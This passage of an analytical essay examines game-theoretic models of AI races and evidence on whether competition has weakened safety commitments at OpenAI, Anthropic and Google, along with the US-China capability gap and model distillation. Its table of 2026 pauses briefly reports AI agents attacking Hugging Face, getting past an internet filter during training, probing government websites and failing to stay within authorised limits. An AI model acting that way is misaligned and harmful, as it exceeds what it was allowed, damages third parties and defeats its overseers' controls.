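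Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is *enmity*. A team with *e* = 0 doesn't care who wins, while a team with *e* = 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues leave out values of *e* above 1, which would describe teams that prefer a disaster to a rival's success.

In the model, beliefs about the rival's values affect enmity (*e*). An American who thinks Chinese superintelligence would be no better than extinction has an *e* of 1. One who would hate to live under Chinese dominance, but thinks a disaster would be four times as bad, has an *e* of 0.25. Enmity also depends on how much the winner gains. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, point out that even bitter enemies are unlikely to sacrifice much safety for a slightly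 better fighter jet. So premise 2 (the rival's values are bad) and premise 3 (the lead gives lasting power) both raise *e*.

### How much safety each team gives up

In the first case, no team knows any team's capability, including its own. All the teams therefore face the same choice and pick the same *s*, so each wins with probability 1/*n*. Armstrong and colleagues think AI researchers were in roughly this position, because they knew what resources they had but not how hard the problem was.

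To find *s*, suppose a team lowers its safety by a tiny amount *ε*. Its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*. Winning is worth *s* to the team and losing is worth *s*(1 − *e*), a difference of *se*, so the higher chance of winning adds *ε* × *se*/*μ* to its expected payoff. But the team would have won anyway with probability 1/*n*, and in that case its AI is now more likely to fail by *ε*, which reduces the expected payoff by *ε*/*n*.

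Teams stop cutting when the benefit equals the cost:

*se*/*μ* = 1/*n*, so *s* = *μ*/(*ne*).

If this value exceeds 1, the teams choose total safety. The formula matches the paper's, and the chance of disaster is 1 − *s*.

With two teams and *μ* = 0.5, an enmity of 1 gives *s* = 0.25 and a 75 percent chance of disaster. Reducing enmity to 0.5 lowers that chance to 50 percent, and reducing it to 0.25 lowers the chance to zero.

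When *e* is 1, each team has an expected score of 0.125, compared with 0.5 if both took full precautions. But a team that took full precautions alone would always lose, because cutting corners would give its rival an advantage larger than any possible difference in capability. In the model, two teams that both understand the danger can therefore still create a 75 percent chance of disaster.

It also shows how the rival-threat argument can make a race more dangerous. If both governments had thought a rival's victory a quarter as bad as a disaster and came to think it equally bad, the risk in this example would rise from 0 to 75 percent. Even a true warning about a rival increases the danger if it raises enmity on both sides. An advocate can still point out that at *e* = 1 a team that gave up would score 0, so each team individually does better by racing.

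In this version of the model, adding competitors makes disaster more likely. At *e* = 0.5, going from two teams to five raises the chance of disaster from 50 to 80 percent.

### Why knowing more can be dangerous

Armstrong and colleagues also work out what happens when each team knows only its own capability, and when every team knows everyone's. For two teams and *μ* = 0.5, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

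| Enmity | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows them all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 83% | 83% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |
| 0.25 | 0% | 73% | 42% |

When each team knows only its own capability, weak teams drive safety down. A weak team seldom wins, so it seldom suffers from its own lack of precautions, but each cut in safety still improves its chances. Stronger teams then have to give up safety to stay ahead. With two teams, a team of capability *x* chooses a safety level of *x*/(1 + *e*), capped at 1. At *e* = 0.5, even the strongest possible team in the table chooses 0.33, compared with 0.5 when no team knows any team's capability, including its own.

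When the teams have full information about each other, the danger comes from close races. The leader's safety level is its lead in capability divided by enmity (*e*), up to a maximum of 1. Suppose the two capabilities are 0.4 and 0.2 and enmity is 0.5. The leader chooses a safety level of 0.4 and just wins, with a 60 percent chance of disaster. The second team chooses 0.2. It has no reason to go lower, because winning at 0.2 is worth 0.2 to it, the same as letting the leader win (0.4 × 0.5).

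Both *μ* and enmity affect whether it is worse for teams to know only their own capability or everyone's. With *μ* = 3 and *e* = 1, the risk is zero if no team knows any team's capability, 15 percent if each team knows only its own, and 30 percent if all teams know everyone's. When teams know only their own capability, the winner is dangerous only if both teams are weak, which becomes rare as *μ* grows. When they know everyone's, the two teams only have to be close in capability.

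The leader's rule partly supports Aschenbrenner and Amodei, who want the United States to have a lead it can use to make AI safer. But under the rule, the leader's level of safety depends on its lead divided by enmity. If export controls doubled both the American lead and enmity, the leader would be exactly as careful as before.

Armstrong and colleagues get these results by assuming that the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu and colleagues add luck and use a number *m*, which they call *decisiveness*, to set how much it matters. If one state's score is 0.2 higher than its rival's, it wins about 55 percent of the time when *m* is 1, 73 percent when *m* is 5, and 98 percent when *m* is 20. A state gains more by cutting corners in a decisive race, so decisive races are usually more dangerous.

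Luck also changes how information affects safety. In the main example plotted by Emery-Xu and colleagues, where enmity is 0.9, full knowledge of both states' capabilities is safer than private knowledge when *m* is below 6 and more dangerous when *m* is above 6. Even a close rival gains little by cutting corners on safety if the result is mostly chance, while a state that learns it is far behind may stop trying.

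According to one model, a little extra speed becomes more likely to decide a race as the technology matures. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists were still publishing important results. Once the estimates narrowed, the United States spent heavily and pressed ahead. This fits the model, but the country had also entered a world war by then, which would have increased secrecy and spending anyway. The model is more useful as a warning about hype. If governments wrongly believe that a little more speed will decide the race, they will give up safety for almost no improvement in their chances of winning.

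Emery-Xu and colleagues also assume that democracies mind disasters more than autocracies do, by analogy with evidence that democracies take more care to avoid casualties in war. In their model, a democracy chooses less safety when racing an autocracy than when racing another democracy. This gives Americans a reason to worry about an autocratic rival, but it also means that a democracy gives up some of its caution once it joins the race.

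### Leaders and laggards

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, each team chooses once. In *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), two states decide repeatedly whether to deploy a risky technology now or wait until they understand it better. The state that is behind may catch up while the leader waits.

If enmity is moderate or the laggard isn't very capable, the laggard takes a large risk only if it catches up, so a close race is more dangerous. If enmity is high and the laggard is capable enough to have a real chance, it would rather deploy something it barely understands than wait and lose. Catching up then reduces the danger, because the laggard can compete without taking such a large risk.

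These results depend on the assumptions that waiting makes the technology safer and that a state can win from behind. If both hold for AI, a moderate American lead over a capable and frightened China could be more dangerous than either a tie or a lead so large that China gave up. Aschenbrenner and Amodei mostly discuss how the leader would use its lead, but in these models the laggard's behaviour matters just as much.

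Stafford and colleagues also find that safety research can increase the risk of disaster. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a state can deploy a weak system with a 5 percent risk of disaster or a strong one with a 25 percent risk, and that it chooses the weak one. If researchers then reduce the strong system's risk to 15 percent, the state may find that acceptable and switch, tripling the risk it takes. Further safety improvements eventually bring the total risk down. The effect is less of a worry when enmity is high, since states may already be using the riskiest version.

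*The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) examines a deal in which the leader shares some of its technical discoveries and the laggard agrees not to pursue one kind of technology. The deal needs no outside enforcement if both sides would lose by breaking it. When the rewards of leading are high, whether the deal can work depends on how far ahead the leader is.

### When regulation helps and when it harms

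*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) concludes that safety rules can make the competitors worse off. In its evolutionary model, players copy whoever is doing well instead of calculating the best move. Each race takes many rounds. A safe player takes precautions, which lower its payoff, and moves at speed 1. An unsafe player skips them and moves at a higher speed *v*, but with probability *p* it suffers a disaster and loses everything it has gained.

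Two unsafe players finish *v* times as fast as two safe ones and keep their gains with probability 1 − *p*. When the final prize is close and much larger than the earnings along the way, both are therefore better off safe if *v*(1 − *p*) < 1, or *p* > 1 − 1/*v*. But an unsafe player facing a safe one takes the whole prize if it avoids disaster, so safe behaviour spreads by imitation only if *p* > 1 − 1/(3*v*), which is a much harder condition to meet.

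If cutting corners makes a player 1.5 times as fast, the thresholds are about 33 and 78 percent. Between them, everyone would do better by being safe, but imitation leads everyone to cut corners, so regulation helps. Above 78 percent, players learn to be safe without regulation. Below 33 percent, Han and colleagues think regulation would do harm by slowing useful innovation. With more than two competitors, regulation helps over a wider range.

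The conclusion changes when the prize is far away. Safe players then tend to dominate because they earn more along the way, even in some cases where risk-taking would give everyone a higher average payoff. In those cases, Han and colleagues would encourage speed and relax monitoring.

Han and colleagues' case against regulation depends on measuring welfare as the players' average payoff. With *v* = 1.5, unsafe development scores higher on this measure even when it carries a 30 percent chance of disaster. That might be reasonable if the disaster bankrupted a company, but not if it killed people who had no part in the race. Han and colleagues report that their early-prize results hold when competitors share the harm, but this still leaves out harm to the rest of the public. The model also assumes a population of players that can watch many races and copy the winners, whereas a race to superintelligence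 might happen only once, between two countries.

### New models from 2025 and 2026

Recent models differ on whether the prospect of a bad enough disaster would make rivals hold back. In Armstrong and colleagues' model it does, because a worse disaster makes losing seem mild by comparison and so lowers *e*. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), players race however large the catastrophe would be, and deploy "as if the risk were not there".

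Accelerating can be rational if nothing a state does will restrain its rival and going first adds no danger, because then only the prize matters. RAND's game assumed both conditions for a country whose rival had already sped up. This formalizes the advocates' claim that China will not stop.

If rivals respond to each other, restraint becomes possible. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, September 2026), which followed Amodei's call for pacing, models two companies that can change speed at any time. In the model, safety knowledge advances steadily but more slowly than a company racing at full speed. Whenever the leading AI gets ahead of that knowledge, both companies face a continuing risk of a disaster that would permanently end their profits.

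In a simple case, that risk is constant and both companies' profits grow by 20 percent a year if they both race. If both instead match the pace of safety knowledge, which is half as fast, their profits grow by 10 percent a year with no risk. Both do better by matching that pace if the risk from racing is more than 10 percent a year, because the risk then outweighs the extra growth.

Each company is still tempted to pull ahead. Fudenberg and Koh look for stable outcomes, in which neither company wants to change its strategy if the other keeps its own. Of their racing and pacing strategies, only racing is stable when the risk is low, and only pacing is stable when the risk is high. In between, both are stable, so what the companies do depends on what they expect of each other. Faster safety progress and more patience both favour pacing, but racing can remain stable even if safety knowledge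 advances almost as fast as AI can.

Secrecy makes it harder to pace AI development. If a company can improve its internal models for months before anyone outside sees them, it can build a larger lead before its rival responds. Placing outside evaluators in the companies, as Amodei has proposed, could shorten that delay.

An earlier model by the same economists, *Racing to Ruin* (July 2026), assumes that stopping is permanent and that the danger comes from advancing the technology, not from using what already exists. If each company can see immediately when the other stops, neither goes beyond the point where the proportional gain in profit from further progress falls to the level of the disaster risk. A company can safely stop there because it knows the other will notice and stop too. If the companies take too long to notice, they may race until disaster is certain.

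Better monitoring doesn't always help, even in this model. When each company doubts that its rival is rational, faster detection can tempt it to wait for the other to stop first, though even faster detection can remove that temptation.

Armstrong and colleagues find instead that information is dangerous, but their model involves a different kind of information. Their teams learn how capable their rivals are before making a single choice, whereas Fudenberg and Koh's companies learn what their rivals are doing and can respond. Publishing a close rival's test scores could therefore lead developers to take more risks, while proof that the rival had stopped training could lead them to take fewer.

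Fudenberg and Koh study companies and say only that their results might also apply to the United States and China. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) focus more directly on governments and argue that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence.

### Does safety always cost speed?

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, each unit of safety reduces progress by one unit. Halving that reduction would have the same effect as doubling *μ*. With two teams and an original *μ* of 0.5, the risk would fall from 75 to 50 percent at *e* = 1, and from 50 percent to zero at *e* = 0.5.

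Some safety may not slow a team down. In *ai arms race*, a LessWrong discussion of the paper, a commenter suggests that teams need to be safe in some respects for their systems to work in the real world. If a team has to reach a safety level of 0.6 before anyone can use its AI, and only further safety slows it down, then it gains nothing by going below 0.6. At *e* = 1, the chance of disaster would then be 40 percent instead of 75.

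*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, which Askell, Brundage and Hadfield wrote at OpenAI in 2019, lists other reasons for companies to be careful: customers who prefer safe products, damage to reputation, lawsuits and the threat of regulation. They think these incentives are weaker in AI than in most industries, because buyers can't easily judge how safe a complex system is and some of the harm falls on people who never bought it.

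The safety that customers pay for may also be the wrong kind. A business will notice if a model deletes its files, but it probably won't notice whether the developer spent three months checking that the next model can't escape its control. That check still takes time, so the trade-off is most plausible for the rare disasters that matter most to the rival-threat argument. (What developers have actually done under competition is a separate question.)

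### Would a disaster hit everyone?

*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) notes that Armstrong and colleagues give every competitor a payoff of zero after a disaster, whoever caused it. This assumption makes sense for superintelligence that escapes all control, but less so for a faulty military system that mostly harms the army using it.

A state has less reason to hurry if a rival's accident would leave it better off than the rival's success would. Suppose again that there are two teams, *μ* is 0.5 and *e* is 1, but a team scores 0.5 when its rival's AI fails, because the damage falls mostly on the rival. Each team is then more willing to let the other go first and fail. Repeating the earlier derivation gives a safety level of 0.5, so the chance of disaster falls from 75 to 50 percent.

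But the risk of a shared disaster also gives rivals a reason to cooperate. Askell and colleagues include large shared losses among five conditions that make cooperation easier. The others are trust, large gains from cooperating, little to lose if a partner cheats, and little to gain from cheating. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, companies pace themselves only because a disaster would ruin both.

### Is there only one winner?

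Askell and colleagues share Arbel and Tokson's doubt that AI development has a finish line. If coming second is nearly as good as coming first, enmity is low and developers have less reason to cut corners. Askell and colleagues don't predict this, and they warn that even an endless race can reward haste when competitors are close.

The losing state could also cause the disaster. Emery-Xu and colleagues model this by counting the loser's precautions towards overall safety, as would be the case if both states ran dangerous tests. Each state then gets less of the benefit of its own caution, so both become less careful. If the two states' precautions count equally, the figures in the original example rise from 75, 50 and 0 percent to 87.5, 62.5 and 12.5 percent.

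A race without a single winner is safer if second place is worth having, and more dangerous if the loser can also cause a disaster. Both conditions could hold for AI, because a company that comes second can still sell its models, and those models might still escape.

### Do countries act as single players?

Armstrong and colleagues recommend merging teams to reduce the number of competitors. The United States and China each have several leading AI companies, but merging them into one national project per country could make the race more dangerous. When nobody knows who is ahead, the chance of disaster in the model depends on the number of teams multiplied by their enmity. If *μ* is 0.5, five companies with an enmity of 0.25 towards one another face a 60 percent chance of disaster, while two national projects with an enmity of 1 face a 75 percent chance. A merger makes the race safer only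 if it reduces the number of teams by a larger factor than it increases their enmity.

Governments and companies also count different losses. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, companies care about a disaster only because it ends their profits, and they note that pacing would be easier if companies also counted some of the harm to society. A government that values its citizens' lives should therefore find restraint easier than a company. But it may also fear a foreign rival more, and a president who wants to pace AI still has to control companies that want to beat one another.

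## Whether competition has reduced safety in practice

Most models of AI races predict that rivals will give up some safety to get ahead. This prediction can be roughly checked against the public record of AI companies and governments. The best evidence for it would be a case where a company or government dropped or shortened a safety step and gave a rival as the reason, and where nothing else explains the change better.

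Cases in which competition reduced safety are hard to find, partly because the record is incomplete. A company that quietly skips a test seldom says why, and precautions that nobody proposed are not recorded. The record can also overstate the effect of competition, because a company that wants to drop an expensive promise for other reasons can blame its competitors.

A dropped safety step doesn't by itself show that competition reduced safety. In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from its main safety policy, the Preparedness Framework. According to Fortune (2025), tests of whether a model could spread disinformation and undermine democracy went from mandatory to voluntary. OpenAI said it would handle persuasion through other rules, such as its ban on using its products for political campaigns, and did not mention competitors. The change may have made its models less safe, but it is weak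 evidence about the effect of competition.

### OpenAI's competitor clause

The same revision said OpenAI may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system "without comparable safeguards". OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires the company first to rigorously confirm what the other developer has done. It must then judge that weakening its own safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change publicly, and remain more protective than the other developer "in order to avoid a race to the bottom on safety". Fortune reported that critics objected to the clause.

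The last condition would keep two companies with this clause from repeatedly undercutting each other, because each would have to stay more protective than the other. But both could still lower their protections to just above those of the least careful developer in the world.

The condition about overall risk works better for misuse than for loss of control. If a terrorist can already get help with a biological weapon from a careless company's model, a second model with the same weakness may add little danger. But each AI system that escapes its developer's control adds a new danger, whatever other companies have released. The clause covers AI self-improvement as well as biological, chemical and cyber risks, so OpenAI would have to apply the condition much more strictly to some of these risks than to others.

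The clause only permits OpenAI to weaken its safeguards. The company promised to announce any use of it, and such an announcement would be much better evidence that competition has reduced safety than the clause is.

### Anthropic's dropped pledge

Anthropic's policy change of 24 February 2026 is a stronger case. The company's original policy, from 2023, implicitly required it to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures could not keep up, according to PC Gamer. The new version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) promises a delay in only two situations, both of which concern "highly capable" models, roughly those that could do or greatly speed up the work of large, top-tier research teams:

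- If Anthropic has or will soon have such a model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon follow, it will delay as needed to show that it has contained catastrophic risk. This promise lasts "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead".
- If every competitor with such a model has strong safety measures, Anthropic will delay until its own are at least as good.

A close race with at least one careless competitor fits neither description, so Anthropic does not promise to delay in that situation, which models of AI races predict is the most dangerous.

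Anthropic attributed the change to "a collective action problem". It argued that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong protections, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Semafor reported that an Anthropic executive told TIME it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead". The company also cited "heightened competition" in a statement to Business Insider, according to Firstpost.

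It is less clear how much safety Anthropic gave up. Williams and Freund point out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a post for the research group GovAI, that the company kept all its existing protections but weakened its promises about future models. For example, a security standard meant to stop foreign states from stealing its models is now only an industry-wide recommendation.

The old pledge also had an escape clause, which widened over time. In 2023 Anthropic said it might loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer bringing the world close to catastrophe. The second version allowed weaker protections if a competitor was about to pass one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards, and by 2026 this exception had become the normal policy.

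Anthropic (2026) gave other reasons. Its tests often could not establish whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, especially in biology, and a RAND report had called the highest standard of security "currently not possible". Williams and Freund add that the old policy discouraged Anthropic from admitting that a model was dangerous, because doing so could have forced it to pause.

These are good reasons to rewrite the policy, but they don't fully explain why Anthropic dropped the pledge to pause. A company that can't yet make a system safe could wait until it can. Anthropic dropped the pledge because it thought other developers wouldn't wait, so competition is still a large part of the explanation.

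Anthropic admitted that the situation it feared, in which a careful company pauses and careless ones overtake it, "has not yet arisen". It weakened its promise because of what it expected competitors to do, which fits the race models.

The change may have made such expectations worse. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz argues that others had relied on Anthropic's promises, and that breaking them made future coordination between laboratories and governments harder. Williams and Freund worry that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments, but they still prefer the change to a promise Anthropic would not have kept.

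### Google's weapons pledge and OpenAI's shorter tests

In 2018, after employees protested against a Pentagon contract for analysing drone footage, Google published a list of AI applications it would not pursue, including weapons and surveillance that violated international norms. Google removed the list in February 2025. In a blog post about the change, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a Google executive, cited global competition for AI leadership and wrote that "democracies should lead in AI development".

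This time Google cited rivalry between states as its reason for dropping the pledge. But it also had a commercial reason, because Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI had all moved into defence work in the last months of 2024. People disagree about whether the change reduced safety. Someone who wants democracies to have the best weapons could think it made the world safer. The pledge was also never a precaution against losing control of AI.

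The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had shortened its safety testing. Some testers got only days to examine new models, compared with months for GPT-4, and the newspaper's sources blamed competitive pressure.

OpenAI's framework suggests another explanation for the shorter testing. The company could now improve its models more often with less new training, so it wanted automated tests that could keep up with frequent releases, and occasional deeper checks. A short test may be enough for a minor update but is harder to justify for a model with new abilities. The reports are fairly good evidence that competition shortened testing at OpenAI, though they rely on anonymous insiders and don't establish how many dangerous faults the shorter tests missed.

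### The pauses of 2026

If competition always won, no leading company would hold back a model voluntarily. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both did:

| When | What the company held back | Immediate reason |
|---|---|---|
| August | OpenAI paused some training of its latest models for two weeks | Its agents had attacked Hugging Face in July |
| September | OpenAI paused training and other tool-using work on its most capable models | An agent had got past an internet filter during training |
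| September | OpenAI shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | In internal tests, the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits |
| November | Anthropic delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, and paused the general release of new advanced models | Amodei called the training delay a precaution, not a response to an incident |

(OpenAI described the August pause in its own *Path to Astra*, the Press Trust of India reported the cause of the September one, and Reuters reported the shelved release, citing The Wall Street Journal. The Associated Press instead linked the September pause to agents that had probed US government websites.)

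Most of what OpenAI did was a response to incidents. A company whose agents have just broken into another company has strong legal and commercial reasons to stop, even when competition is fierce. These pauses are therefore weak evidence against the models, which predict that competitors will take too many risks before an incident, not that they will carry on after one.

Anthropic's delay is harder to explain in this way. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that Amodei said no safety or security problem had prompted it, and that he described the delays to the company's models as "costly". UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that dozens of engineers had moved from improving the models' abilities to safety and security work, and that more than 100 other employees were following. Smaller-scale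 research continued, and Amodei said he would extend the delay if he wasn't satisfied by January.

This was probably easier because OpenAI had just shelved a model and was less likely to overtake Anthropic in six weeks. Still, Anthropic did not wait for a promise from OpenAI. UA.News reports that Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published their own proposal for limits on superintelligence a few hours after Amodei's announcement.

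The American lead over China may also have helped. Amodei estimates the lead at 6 to 12 months, so a six-week delay would use up between about an eighth and a quarter of it, even if China lost no time. A company with a two-week lead might have decided differently. But several explanations fit a single delay equally well, and nobody has seen Anthropic make the same choice with China close behind.

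Anthropic's shares jumped on the news, according to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026). Perhaps investors thought that Anthropic would not lose its position in six weeks, or that a safer model would sell better. One day's trading is poor evidence for either explanation, especially since Anthropic had been listed for only 11 days and its value had already fallen from $2 trillion to about $1.3 trillion.

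In February the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind suggested that no company could slow down by itself without help from regulators, Semafor reported. By November Anthropic had slowed down by itself for at least six weeks. A year's delay would be a much harder test, because competitors would have time to release several new models. Anthropic planned to publish a policy framework on the pace of development by 15 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026).

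### When competition raises standards

Competition can also push companies towards safety. Amodei calls this the "Race to the Top" and gives hiring as an example. When recruits join Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, Amodei asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. After a few such conversations, he says, those companies become much more interested in the practice. He also concedes that a race to the bottom driven by commercial competition is "very real".

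Some independent evidence supports his claim. Williams and Freund count 11 other companies that have adopted safety frameworks similar to Anthropic's since 2023, and lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union drew on those frameworks. By November 2026 Anthropic had begun to honour its September commitment to embed outside evaluators. ANI reported that Altman had promised to match that commitment, and the White House accord recommended similar steps.

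But it matters which safety measures spread. A company can publish a framework, add a filter against questions about biological weapons or admit outside evaluators without falling far behind. Anthropic, which describes the cost of its current safeguards as reasonable, dropped the promise that could have delayed it the most. It promises to make a significant effort to match a competitor's better safeguard if the cost is similar or lower, but says it will not necessarily delay a model to do so.

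This suggests that competition raises standards when safety work is quick and visible, and lowers them when it takes months. That would be consistent with both Amodei's account and the race models, since the models assume that safety work slows development. There are too few cases to establish the pattern, and the six-week delay does not fit it.

Anthropic endorsed California's SB 53 in September 2025, shortly before it became law. The law requires large developers to publish safety frameworks, which Anthropic already did, so it would demand little new from the company and would bind its competitors too. Williams and Freund argue that if competition is what keeps Anthropic from doing more, the company should campaign harder for strong regulation than it has.

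### Rival companies and rival states

OpenAI described its rivals differently to different audiences. In March 2025, when it wanted the White House to avoid burdensome rules, it warned of the Chinese Communist Party. In its safety framework a month later, it said the behaviour of "another frontier AI model developer" might justify weaker safeguards. Anthropic's policy likewise refers to competitors and other developers. It mentions foreign states mainly as possible attackers and thieves, and does not cite a Chinese lead as a reason to abandon the pledge to pause.

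The distinction isn't perfect, because a Chinese company is also a developer. If DeepSeek released a dangerous model with few safeguards, OpenAI could invoke its clause. But a company that fears losing customers next month has to watch its closest competitors, and a Chinese laboratory six months behind could not catch up during a six-week delay. The Indian Express' *Anthropic revises AI safety pledge as competition heats up* lists OpenAI, xAI and Google, all American, as the sources of intense competition for Anthropic.

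Most of the documented pressure on safety comes from competition among American companies, while competition with China appears mainly in public statements by companies and politicians. The clearest exception is Google's decision to drop its pledge not to use AI for weapons. This evidence only covers companies, though, and a government that feared losing a war might give up far more safety than a company would to keep its customers.

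The American government's record is harder to interpret. On his first day back in office, in January 2025, Trump revoked Biden's order on AI, which had required developers of the most powerful models to share safety test results with the government. Transformer notes that DeepSeek released its R1 model the same day, but Trump had promised the repeal during his campaign, so R1 can't have been the cause. According to Abiri, the administration said it wanted to protect "American technological leadership". In a speech in Paris that February, Vance warned that excessive regulation "could kill a transformative industry" and that authoritarian regimes were using AI to strengthen their armies and spy services.

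The Trump administration removed a safety requirement when it revoked Biden's executive order on AI, and it gave competition as a reason. But Republicans had objected to the order before the election, and many of them oppose regulation of any industry, so Trump might well have revoked it even if China had no AI companies.

Rivalry with China can still reduce safety indirectly. A rule binding every leading American company would remove much of the pressure they put on one another, and it wouldn't need China's consent. Companies that point to China when lobbying against such a rule help keep the domestic race going. Anthropic cited "an anti-regulatory political climate" as one reason for changing its policy, and wrote that the government had come to put AI competitiveness ahead of safety. So fear of China may have contributed to the loss of the pledge, even though no Chinese laboratory was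 close to overtaking Anthropic.

### Does talk of a race change public opinion?

The indirect effect would be larger if hearing about a race made voters less willing to support regulation. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) measured support for regulation in seven countries by asking people to rate, on a seven-point scale, how much they agreed that AI requires it. Support was highest in China, Britain and the United States, and lowest in India and South Africa, where it was still substantial. People who thought AI was a high risk or knew more about it were more supportive. Political ideology made no difference.

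These answers are evidence against the idea that citizens of the two main rivals want an unregulated race. But the question didn't mention a rival, and it is easier to agree that AI needs regulation in general than to accept a law that might help a rival.

Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe tested race messages more directly in a survey of American adults in 2018. They gave randomly chosen groups a patriotic message about American leadership, a warning about the risks of an arms race, an appeal to common humanity, or no message. They then asked whether the United States should invest more in military AI to avoid falling behind China, and whether it should cooperate with China even if that meant giving up some of its advantages. People who read the warning agreed more strongly with cooperation than with investment.

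The experiment suggests that warnings about the dangers of racing can persuade people as well as warnings about the dangers of losing. However, it took place before ChatGPT was released and concerned military spending and diplomacy, not rules for companies. A closer test would be to ask two randomly chosen groups about the same safety law, after telling only one group that China has no similar law.

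## Whether slowing down would lose the lead

Premise 5 of the rival-threat argument is that a country that slows down loses its lead. Whether this is true of the United States depends on how far ahead it is and on how much of China's speed comes from following American companies. An American slowdown would also slow Chinese laboratories if they mostly follow, but not if they mostly make their own progress.

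### How large the lead is

The research group Epoch AI combines many tests into one index of capability. Every model at the top of that index since 2023 has been American, and Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months. The gap has ranged from four to 14 months.

Epoch measures the US lead by public release dates. This understates the lead because Anthropic and OpenAI often withhold their best models for months, while Chinese laboratories tend to release theirs quickly. ChinaTalk therefore adds two months, its author's personal estimate, and puts the actual lead at about nine months.

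The UK's AI Security Institute found a smaller gap in July 2026, putting leading Chinese models four to seven months behind the American frontier, down from six to ten months for most of 2025 (NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*). But the institute tested cyber skills, such as finding software flaws and carrying out whole attacks (Dagens PS's *Kinas AI-utvecklare knappar in*). In spring 2026, the US government's testing centre, which also covered mathematics, science and reasoning, had put DeepSeek's V4 Pro about eight months behind. It thought the gap was widening, although an independent index showed it holding steady (The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race*).

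The gap also jumps whenever somebody releases a model. When Moonshot launched Kimi K3 in July, David Sacks argued that the United States could not risk slowing AI down with excessive regulation. At the time, Kimi K3 ranked third in the world on one widely used index. By mid-September it was ninth, according to Associated Press' *As the World Debates the Risks of AI* (2026). In November the best American model scored 65 on the same index and the best Chinese model scored 47, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, though the index had changed its tests in the meantime.

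Stanford University's 2026 AI Index gives a gap of only 2.7 percent, a figure that the Global Times quotes as evidence of American anxiety. This is a difference in scores, and a small difference in scores can correspond to a lag of many months. In Epoch's data for December 2025, DeepSeek's V3.2 scored 144.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 152.0, a difference of about 5 percent. But OpenAI's o4-mini had reached 144.9 in April, so DeepSeek was more than seven months behind. Percentage gaps also shrink when a test becomes too easy, because the best models all score near the maximum.

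All the estimates in months measure how long ago American models were as good as Chinese models are now. Someone deciding whether to slow down needs to know how long China would take to reach today's American level. scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* calls this the forward-looking gap. That gap is harder to estimate because it depends on China's chips and talent, and on how much help China gets from American progress.

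### How Chinese laboratories follow

ChinaTalk calls the help a follower gets from the leader "drafting", after the way cyclists save energy by riding close behind one another. The best-known form is distillation, which means training one model on another's output. When DeepSeek trained a small model on 800,000 examples from its own strongest model, the small model's score on a popular mathematics test rose from 14.6 to 45.8 percent, according to Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*.

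Distillation has become more valuable now that American companies spend more than half their compute on methods related to *reinforcement learning*, in which a model tries many ways to reach a goal and learns from what works. A Chinese company can train on the resulting model's answers without spending compute on the failed attempts.

Chinese companies distill US models on a very large scale. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that five of them had collected more than 180 million messages from its models in five months. Toner (2026) told the US Senate that OpenAI and Google had reported similar campaigns. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents and found that distillation had spread from research into ordinary industrial use, with Beijing's encouragement (The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*).

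Followers can also read published research and adopt methods that Americans have already shown to work. Specialised training data and the simulated tasks used in reinforcement learning often become much cheaper a few months after the leading laboratories buy them. Their spies can steal algorithms or whole models.

China's AI industry also runs largely on American chips, which will supply about two-thirds of its computing power by the end of 2027, according to 80,000 Hours. In 2026 Chinese companies bought more than a million Nvidia graphics cards just within the export limits. Smugglers relabelled better chips with a made-up brand. But the largest channel has been renting chips abroad, mostly in Malaysia and Singapore. In 2025 four engineers flew from Beijing to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives, planning to train a model on about 300 rented servers and fly home with it.

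Some model developers doubt that distillation explains so much. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), by a developer at the AI company Zyphra, argues that distilled data mostly gives a model its starting point and the large gains come from reinforcement learning afterwards. Chinese laboratories could also pay Chinese experts to write training data, but distilling is cheaper. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* calls the impact of the campaigns Anthropic described "very mixed".

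Zhang Yiming, the founder of TikTok's owner, ByteDance, told staff in July that the company would no longer distil other companies' models. He thought distillation could keep closing the gap but would make it hard to overtake anyone, and he acknowledged that giving it up was causing ByteDance to fall behind. Distillation evidently helps, though a rich Chinese company can choose to do without it.

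### What a compute advantage is worth

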